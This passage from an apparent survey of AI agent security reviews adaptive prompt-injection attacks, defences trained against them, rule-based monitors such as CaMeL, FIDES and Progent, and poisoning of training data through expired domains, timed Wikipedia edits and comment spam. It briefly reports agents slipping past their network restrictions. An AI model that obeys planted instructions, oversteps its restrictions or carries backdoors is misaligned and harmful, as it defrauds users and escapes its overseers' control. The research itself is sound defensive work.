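Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave the attacker much less to work with. Their attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only whether a planted text succeeded. A language model keeps a ranked list of past attempts, suggests why the best ones worked and writes a new one, for a small fixed number of rounds. The score of a text *x* is the number of different user requests in which it makes the agent carry out the attacker's task:

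*S*(*x*) = Σ 1[attack succeeds in case *c* with text *x*]

The sum covers several requests because someone who plants text in a hotel review, for example, can't know what each reader's assistant will be doing.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, even this attacker beat four of the five defences that had kept static attacks near zero. Only Progent, which restricts tool calls by rule, held up. PIGuard had blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. That is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached, but the two teams attacked different models, so the attacker's resources explain at most part of the gap.

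Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request was vague. The clerk could tell the assistant to pay $500 to a stated account, to pay the bill in the supplier's e-mail, or, most vaguely, to do whatever the e-mail asks. The last request names no action, so the model has nothing to compare a planted action with.

### Training against attackers that change

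Nasr and colleagues point to a similar finding from research on image classifiers years earlier. Training a classifier on a fixed set of attacks did not protect it against new ones. Only training that kept searching for new attacks as the model improved gave meaningful protection, and only against the types of attack included in the search.

Two experiments from September 2026 show how little training on fixed attacks transfers to other attacks. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the malicious action looked like a natural later step in the user's work, without changing the attacker's goal, the position of the text or the target tool. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, from 14.6% to 33.3% against the guard PIGuard and from 8.3% to 54.2% against another guard, TSGuard. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues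 (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, against fixed attack templates. The success rate of template attacks fell from 13.1% to 5.0%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 31.0% of the time, down from 41.3%.

Three groups therefore trained models against attackers that change their methods. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues published a method called RETA. They first trained an attacking model against an unprotected agent and rewarded it for attacks that succeeded in new ways. They then trained the agent on these attacks. After each tool result, the agent had to reason about whether its next action followed from the user's request. The idea is that an attacker can't change that request, however they reword the planted text.

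He and colleagues tested RETA with six adaptive attacks that had no access to the model's internals. They ran each attack on 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable. The average success rate was 2.92% on one small model and 3.75% on another, which corresponds to 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials. No single attack reached 10%.

Zhang and colleagues' CoER trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker can plant text at several points in one task and adjust later texts to the agent's reactions. The defender scores 1 for completing the user's task safely, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 if the attack succeeds, whether or not the defender completes the task. Each side also trains against saved earlier versions of the other, so that the defender still resists old attacks. In a final stage, the trained attackers attack stronger models, and the defender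 learns from the runs in which those models stayed safe and completed the task.

This reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 0.2% across 1,187 cases, while the share of tasks the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Most of the improvement came from the final stage, as attacks still succeeded 25.8% of the time after the joint training alone.

Yang and colleagues' CoDeL searches for planted texts that often succeed in attacking an agent and take a long time to show in its behaviour. The delay is the number of steps between the agent reading the text and first departing from the user's task. The search favours long delays because the agent's behaviour looks normal for longest in those runs. CoDeL then trains the agent on these texts and searches again. The agent's safety reward runs from +2 for refusing an attack to −8 for carrying it out, and it gets a separate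 reward for progress on the user's task. The attack success rate fell from 36.4% to 4.2%, and the agent completed 83.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 60.2% for the best competing defence.

These are large improvements over training on templates, but the test attackers were weaker than they could have been. CoER's main test attacker could revise its text during a task, but its weights were frozen, so unlike Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker, it could not train against the finished defender. All three groups also tested their own defences, as had the developers of the twelve broken ones.

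### When a larger collection of attacks doesn't help

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The four researchers who developed RETA carried out the study behind the report. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train a model to write injections. They ran both tools on 560 practice tasks, trained agents on the successful attacks, and then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three.

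| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith had found more working attacks for both models (7,132 against 4,282 for Qwen3-4B and 1,783 against 1,671 for Llama-8B), but its attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. That count overstates the evidence, because only the first row shows a large difference, 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other rows differ by one or two tasks out of 40, and the two collections for Llama-8B were almost the same size. The study also compares attacks from two different tools, so it doesn't show that adding attacks to a collection makes an agent worse.

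The proposed explanation is still plausible. An attacking model that finds one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn rewards by rewording it for every new task. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had seen their model satisfy such a measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. To test the explanation, the researchers had a language model extract the strategies behind each collection of attacks and rate, from 0 to 1, how well they accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two rounds.

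PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives an attacking model an extra reward of

*s* × (1 − *E*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the degree to which known strategies explain it. A working attack with a new strategy earns nearly 1 and a reworded old one nearly 0. Its score on the unfamiliar attacks reached about 0.60. Agents trained on these attacks, with a further change to the training method, gave way in at most 10% of the 40 tasks to attackers who had about 250 tries at each. Zorz notes that the researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the test was a hard one.

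The study also shows why attack success rates should be read alongside the other AgentDojo scores. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B had a low attack success rate of 15.0%, but it completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2% before training.

### Figures from the AI companies

OpenAI applied this kind of training to GPT-5.6 on a far larger scale. The attacker, GPT-Red, trained alongside a varied group of defending models and could test draft attacks on a defender before submitting one. When trained against a single defender, the attacker had tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, as RL-Hammer and PISmith did.

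In a test based on a 2025 public hacking contest, GPT-Red could query each model repeatedly, and the models lacked the extra protections they have in OpenAI's products. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded, and all the attacks that human contestants had written for the original contest failed against it. OpenAI also kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire task categories out of GPT-5.6's training. In tests using this held-back material, the model withstood more than half of the attacks each time and 89% in the best case, but many still succeeded.

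The security company NeuralTrust quotes scores for two other tests from the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model in June 2026. The model's robustness was 1.000 for connectors, which link it to services such as e-mail, and 0.910 for function calling, in which developers supply their own tools. OpenAI explained in its card for the earlier GPT-5.2 that these two tests use known attacks, so they are static. Even so, roughly one attack in eleven got past the model in function calling. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

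Anthropic's system cards show that an attacker's success rate depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

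For Claude Fable 5, released in June, the system card gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, according to Digital Applied (2026). The rate was 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for the older Opus 4.6. That increase may reflect a harder test rather than a weaker model, so figures from different cards don't form a reliable trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

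### What repetition does to a low rate

The 63% chance that a hundred independent attempts at a 1% success rate give an attacker is 1 − 0.99^100. The same calculation for other rates gives this table:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

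If a model is made ten times more resistant, an attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The meaning of a published rate also depends on what it counts. If 0.41% were the success rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it were the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the attacker would have succeeded in only about one scenario in 240.

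Real attempts are not independent. Against Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 90% by the twelfth, but it was only 78.6% after 200. The likely reason is that cases differ. If an attack always worked in one case out of five and never in the other four, the success rate would stay at 20% however many attempts were made. Sending the same text to the same model again also adds little, because it will usually fail for the same reason.

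Attackers can succeed more often by learning from failed attempts. OpenAI gave two versions of an attacking model the same number of queries to a defender. The version that could see how its earlier attempts had gone succeeded more often than the one that made separate attempts, and its lead generally grew with the number of queries. Once an attacker has found a text that works on a popular model, perhaps by practising on their own account, they can also send it to thousands of firms that use the same model. The attempts that failed during practice do not protect those firms.

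Lower attack success rates still matter, because many attackers try a copied attack and move on. The failure of every contest attack against GPT-5.6 suggests that training can make such copied attacks close to useless. Higher resistance also makes a determined attacker spend more time and computing power, and gives a firm more failed attempts to notice. But none of the tests with strong adaptive attackers supports relying on the model alone against someone with hundreds of attempts and a strong motive. In the computer-use test, that attacker succeeded more than half the time even with Anthropic's safeguards switched on.

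A firm can limit the number of attempts even if it can't change the model. Suppose a planted e-mail has a 1% chance of working, and the firm's mail system passes only ten messages from an unknown sender to the assistant before a person looks at them. If the attempts are independent, the sender's chance of success is about 10%, compared with 63% for a hundred messages. An attacker with many addresses can get around the limit, and one who has already tested a text elsewhere may need only one message.

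## Experiments on rules enforced outside the model

A mail system that passes on only ten messages from an unknown sender keeps to that limit even if an attacker has fooled the model. Similar rules can limit which tools an agent uses, whom it pays and where it sends data. People who design such rules assume that some attack will eventually fool the model, so they try to restrict what the model can do afterwards.

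### Principles from older computer security

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several US universities, among others, argues that designers should treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. An operating system doesn't need to know whether a program is honest, because it checks each request the program makes for a file or a network connection. For an agent, a reference monitor does the same job. This is a program outside the model that checks every proposed action against a policy before the action runs. The paper sets out five principles:

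- Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that drafts payments doesn't need permission to send them.
- Complete mediation means that every action goes through the monitor. A rule about the payment tool is worth little if the assistant can also reach the bank through a browser that the monitor doesn't cover.
- Tamper resistance means that neither the model nor any outside text can change the monitor, its policy or the other parts on which security depends.
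- Secure information flow means controlling where data goes after the agent has read it. The assistant may need the firm's invoices to write a summary, but it shouldn't put them in a message to a stranger.
- Allowance for human error means planning for users who approve the wrong request and administrators who write a policy too loosely.

Fixed rules have one clear advantage over training. If an administrator removes a permission and the monitor works correctly, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked, whereas a retrained model may allow actions it previously refused.

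### How CaMeL would handle the clerk's request

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models, only one of which reads outside text. Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A planning model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from.

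For the clerk's request, a simplified program might look like this:

```
email   = read_latest_email(sender = "parts supplier")
page    = search_web("parts supplier")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", email, page)
bill    = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
show_to_clerk(summary)
draft_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The planning model writes all six lines before the interpreter opens the e-mail, and it never sees what the variables contain.

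Suppose the e-mail includes a planted instruction to forward the firm's other invoices to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return text. The program has no line that forwards anything, so the attack fails even if the quarantined model has no resistance to prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a new one.

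A forged account number is harder to stop because the program already contains a payment, and the false number arrives in `bill.account` without changing the plan. Wang and colleagues warn that swapped values like this often get past defences that check only which action the agent takes. CaMeL can deal with them through a separate security policy for each tool. The firm could require every account number to come from the clerk or from its own supplier list. The interpreter has recorded that this number came from an e-mail, so it stops the payment or asks the clerk to confirm it. Without that policy, the draft payment would go ahead.

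The quarantined model also writes the summary, and planted text could make it state that the supplier has changed banks. The program would then show that summary to the clerk, as planned. Labelling the summary as derived from outside mail wouldn't help much, because a true summary would have the same label. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give the example of an e-mail that causes the summary to be empty. A stricter policy could require everything in a message to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant couldn't summarise outside mail.

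Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's developers excluded attacks of this kind from its goals. The false sentence can still lead to a wrong payment. If the clerk believes it and types the new account number into the next request, CaMeL will treat the number as trusted because it came from the user.

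### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Narisetty and colleagues cite the original results on AgentDojo, where CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a larger downside to CaMeL when they reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, first with its security policies off and then with them on.

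| | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks. Most attacks had failed without the policies, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that no sensible program for the user's task would contain. The fixed plan still failed in one of those 97 combinations with each model. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the text in the file could determine which branch ran.

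Chang and colleagues found a similar trade-off on new test cases. CaMeL let through 2.5% of attacks, the lowest rate of any defence they tried, compared with 17.5% for an undefended agent, but it completed only 27.5% of tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. Many firms would prefer PromptArmor's result, although the researchers did not test either defence against an attacker who kept adapting to it.

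Under CaMeL, some tasks fail because the model has to write the whole program in advance, and stronger models are better at this. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so these figures don't include tasks lost because a policy forbids them, which a better model couldn't recover.

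### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, relies on information flow control: it labels data by trust and secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go. A result is trusted only if all its inputs are trusted, so one untrusted e-mail makes the whole summary untrusted. The secrecy label lists the people who may read a piece of data. For a result that combines *x* and *y*, the rule is

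readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a budget, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

These rules are simple to apply to ordinary software but awkward to apply to a language model, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input influenced a given sentence of its output. It is safest to assume that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the result as label explosion, in which labels accumulate until they no longer distinguish one piece of data from another. An ordinary agent that reads a single outside e-mail would lose permission to take any important action for the rest of the task.

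FIDES avoids some of this by storing untrusted data in variables that the planning model can't see. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner works one step at a time and may open a variable when it needs to, but doing so makes its whole context untrusted. The planner can also ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an e-mail contains a meeting request. A yes or no carries only one bit, which is too little to contain a planted instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

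The rules can also treat the parts of one action differently. For an outgoing message, FIDES can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. The clerk's assistant then couldn't send the summary to an address it found in the supplier's e-mail, but it could send it to the finance manager, even if the summary contained false sentences.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and AgentDojo's static attacks. Of these attacks, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. However, they had marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, so the test couldn't show what happens when someone labels a dangerous field as trusted. They also discounted three apparent successes against FIDES after inspecting them by hand. One of their reasons for discounting an attack was that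 it had changed only text.

They measured usefulness in runs without attacks:

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In three suites, FIDES made up part of the drop in completed tasks that the rules had caused. The travel suite was different because the rules let most travel tools run on untrusted data, so they didn't reduce the number of tasks an ordinary agent completed, and because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

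### Privilege rules in Progent

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead places a monitor between an existing agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each with the name of a tool and conditions on the input values. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain e-mail. At first the policy allows only a search for that e-mail. One task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user on Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent e-mails contains a planted instruction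 to forward the inbox to a stranger. The monitor blocks the attempt because no rule lets the agent send e-mail.

Planted text could also trick the rule-writing model into adding a permission. To prevent this, Progent uses a solver, a program that can determine exactly whether one set of conditions fits inside another. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P*′ the proposed replacement. Progent applies the change automatically only if

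*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes did.

Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent stayed about as useful in both tests. Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically, to represent a careless user. Progent also remained effective against Ma and colleagues' automated attacker.

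Its rules check the values in a tool call but not where those values came from. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the bill in the supplier's e-mail, the first policy may have to allow payments to any account, because the assistant doesn't have the account number yet. After the assistant reads a forged e-mail, the rule-writing model could narrow the policy to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this change because it permits fewer payments, and the monitor would then let the fraudulent payment through. A firm could prevent this with a fixed rule that limits payments to its supplier list.

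### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for systems like these comes from static attacks, which was also the weakness of the early evidence for the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. In June 2026, Narisetty's team tested Progent with an attack designed to beat it. The team works at LaunchSafe Research, which builds agent-security tools on the same principle as Progent.

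The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. The test took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired each task with every attack in its suite, and ran everything three times. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that tried to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the malicious action by presenting it as a routine step the user had already authorised.

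| Attack success rate | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which suggests it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues think the softer wording made the agent itself less likely to act. They did not try a search that revised failed attempts, a gradient method, or an attack that stayed within the actions Progent already allowed. The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow the planted orders there even without a defence. Progent survived this one weak adaptive attack, but the test doesn't show whether it would stop the kind of attacker that broke the other twelve defences. Shi and colleagues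 had tried somewhat harder, with three adaptive attacks, including one from an automated tool called AgentVigil. The three raised the success rate only slightly.

Progent's drawbacks were much larger in this setting than in its developers' tests. The share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

The evidence is stronger for a much narrower rule, which checks each answer for known secrets before the user receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code that checked each answer leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits a firm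 that knows which passwords it must keep secret, but nobody can list every false statement a summary might contain.

### Gaps in the enforcement

A monitor can protect only what passes through it, and agents often have several routes to the same result. In an incident at OpenAI, for example, agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, tested controls modelled on CaMeL and Progent in agents that run commands in a computer's shell, and neither control measurably improved security. The controls were simplified adaptations, so this result doesn't count against the original systems, but it does show that their principle is hard to apply to agents of this kind. A single shell command can do many things, and a rule about commands has to cover them all.

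Agents that are each secure on their own can also be insecure when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which one queried a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The summary included an instruction planted in the database, and the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a line of code that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

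The fix gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, and kept all text from tools out of the instruction channel. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and zero with the two channels. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any of these protections.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. A program might set a flag, clear it if a customer's bank balance is low, and then send an e-mail to an outside address if the flag is still set. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that clears the flag, so CaMeL never marks the flag as depending on the balance. The e-mail goes out and reveals that the balance is high. The researchers built their own agent, Randori, on a small programming language and proved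 in Lean that programs in that language can't leak data this way. The proof assumes that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put the right checks on the tools.

### Writing rules and approving exceptions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's job changes with every request, so someone or something has to work out the right permissions each time. Firms also state many rules in words that software can't apply. A monitor can enforce "send no file from this folder", but to enforce "share nothing sensitive" it needs a definition of sensitive. Progent uses a language model to translate such rules into ones the monitor can enforce. If the model gets the translation wrong or is misled by planted text, the monitor will still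 enforce the resulting rule.

The usual way to handle doubtful cases is to ask the user, as many current agents already do before they run code or delete files. If the requests come too often, people may start approving them without reading them, a problem Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

Labels can reduce the number of approval requests, since the agent has to ask only when an action would break a rule. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended FIDES with Prudentia, an agent that takes the rules into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an e-mail lists ten tasks that each require approval, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving each task. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES.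 However, endorsing an e-mail is riskier than approving a single task, because a user who overlooks an instruction planted in the e-mail authorises that too.

Kolluri and colleagues counted requests for approval in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would grant them. Shi and colleagues compared two imaginary users of Progent. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when the user approved everything, and never when the user understood the risks and checked each new permission. Neither study measured how often real people approve a dangerous request, so the protection that approval adds in practice remains unknown.

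### Instructions the user wants the agent to follow

Much ordinary work consists of doing what a document says, such as paying a bill or following a setup guide. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences and judged that 34 could not handle tasks in which the agent must choose its next step based on what it reads. In the FIDES tests, many tasks in the banking suite required the agent to read a file and act on it. The rules blocked these tasks, as intended, and this was a common reason for failure in that suite.

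Garby and colleagues let Randori make exceptions. While writing its program, before seeing any outside text, Randori may endorse particular data for a particular purpose, such as the contents of a file the user has told it to follow. Using MiMo-v2.5, it completed 64.6% of banking tasks with this ability and 54.2% without it. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

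Randori's labels were accurate in those two runs, since the request did come from the file the user had named. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and declared it out of scope for their system. When Garby and colleagues removed the ability to endorse, Randori blocked the fraudulent payment but could no longer pay the genuine bill.

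## Experiments on poisoned training data

The rules in CaMeL, FIDES and Progent deal with text that reaches an agent while it works. They don't cover text planted in training data, because after training there is no document left to label. A model trained on forged pages about the clerk's supplier could put false details in a summary even if every e-mail and web page it read that day was genuine.

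Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers use a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples to turn the model into an assistant and train it to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can tamper with the pretraining text far more easily than with the post-training examples.

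### Getting documents into a training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) demonstrated two ways to do so.

An attacker can poison a training set by buying domains on its list of web addresses, because domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such lists that each cover hundreds of millions of captioned images. Researchers bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests for images without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

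The other method exploits Wikipedia, which publishes a full copy of its English articles twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before the program reaches it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the false text stays in the copy. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English articles, although bans and limits on editing would lower that figure in practice.

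Researchers checked two image collections for signs that someone had used the domain attack and found none. Some propaganda sites may since have been aimed at training data, but that is harder to establish.

Six of the collections now publish a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check it. Three collections released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Checking hashes can also reject harmless images. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, and many of the others had probably been resized or saved in another format. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that editors' corrections could go in. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports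 no change to Wikimedia's copies.

Buying domains and editing Wikipedia give access to only a small part of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments that anyone can post under articles and blog entries. They simulated the posts on saved pages and ran the results through the software that builds Dolma 3, an open training set. A page counts only if it carries comments, the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the page passes the filters for quality and language:

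0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts. The attacker might need more in practice, because some sites block automated posts in ways that the saved pages don't show, and AI companies may filter more strictly than Dolma 3 does.

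### The 250-document experiment

During pretraining, each document shifts the model's weights slightly, making that document's text more probable. If some documents contain ordinary text, then an odd phrase, then gibberish, the model learns to produce gibberish after the phrase. Clean documents do little to undo this because they hardly ever contain the phrase. The model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. This hidden behavior is called a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it is called the trigger.

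Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. For example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. To poison that share of a 260-billion-token training set, an outsider would have to plant 260 million tokens, which is a lot. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. The standard amount of data was 20 tokens per parameter, but the team also trained the two smaller sizes on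 half and on double that amount. It trained three models for each combination.

The backdoor was harmless: on seeing the trigger, the model should produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

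With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. The same pattern appeared in experiments that trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. In the Llama experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

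The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, whether a subtler behaviour would need more documents, or whether the result holds above 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas Graf and colleagues' simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments would probably not have the same effect.

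### Medical misinformation

False claims planted without a trigger can reach anyone who asks about the subject, whereas a backdoor affects only people who use its trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced part of The Pile, a widely used training set, with false medical articles written by an AI model. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors.

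In the vaccine test, one million of the 100 billion training tokens were poisoned, spread across 2,000 articles. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to the paper's figures as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Alber and colleagues paid less than $100 for 50,000 such articles. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical and language benchmarks, so a hospital choosing a model by its scores would have had no warning.

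The researchers tested models with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters by having them complete phrases about medical topics. The models had not been post-trained into assistants, so the study does not show how much of the misinformation would remain after that step.

### Whether later training removes the effect

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested whether poisoning survives post-training, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, and the gibberish attack survived even at 0.001%.

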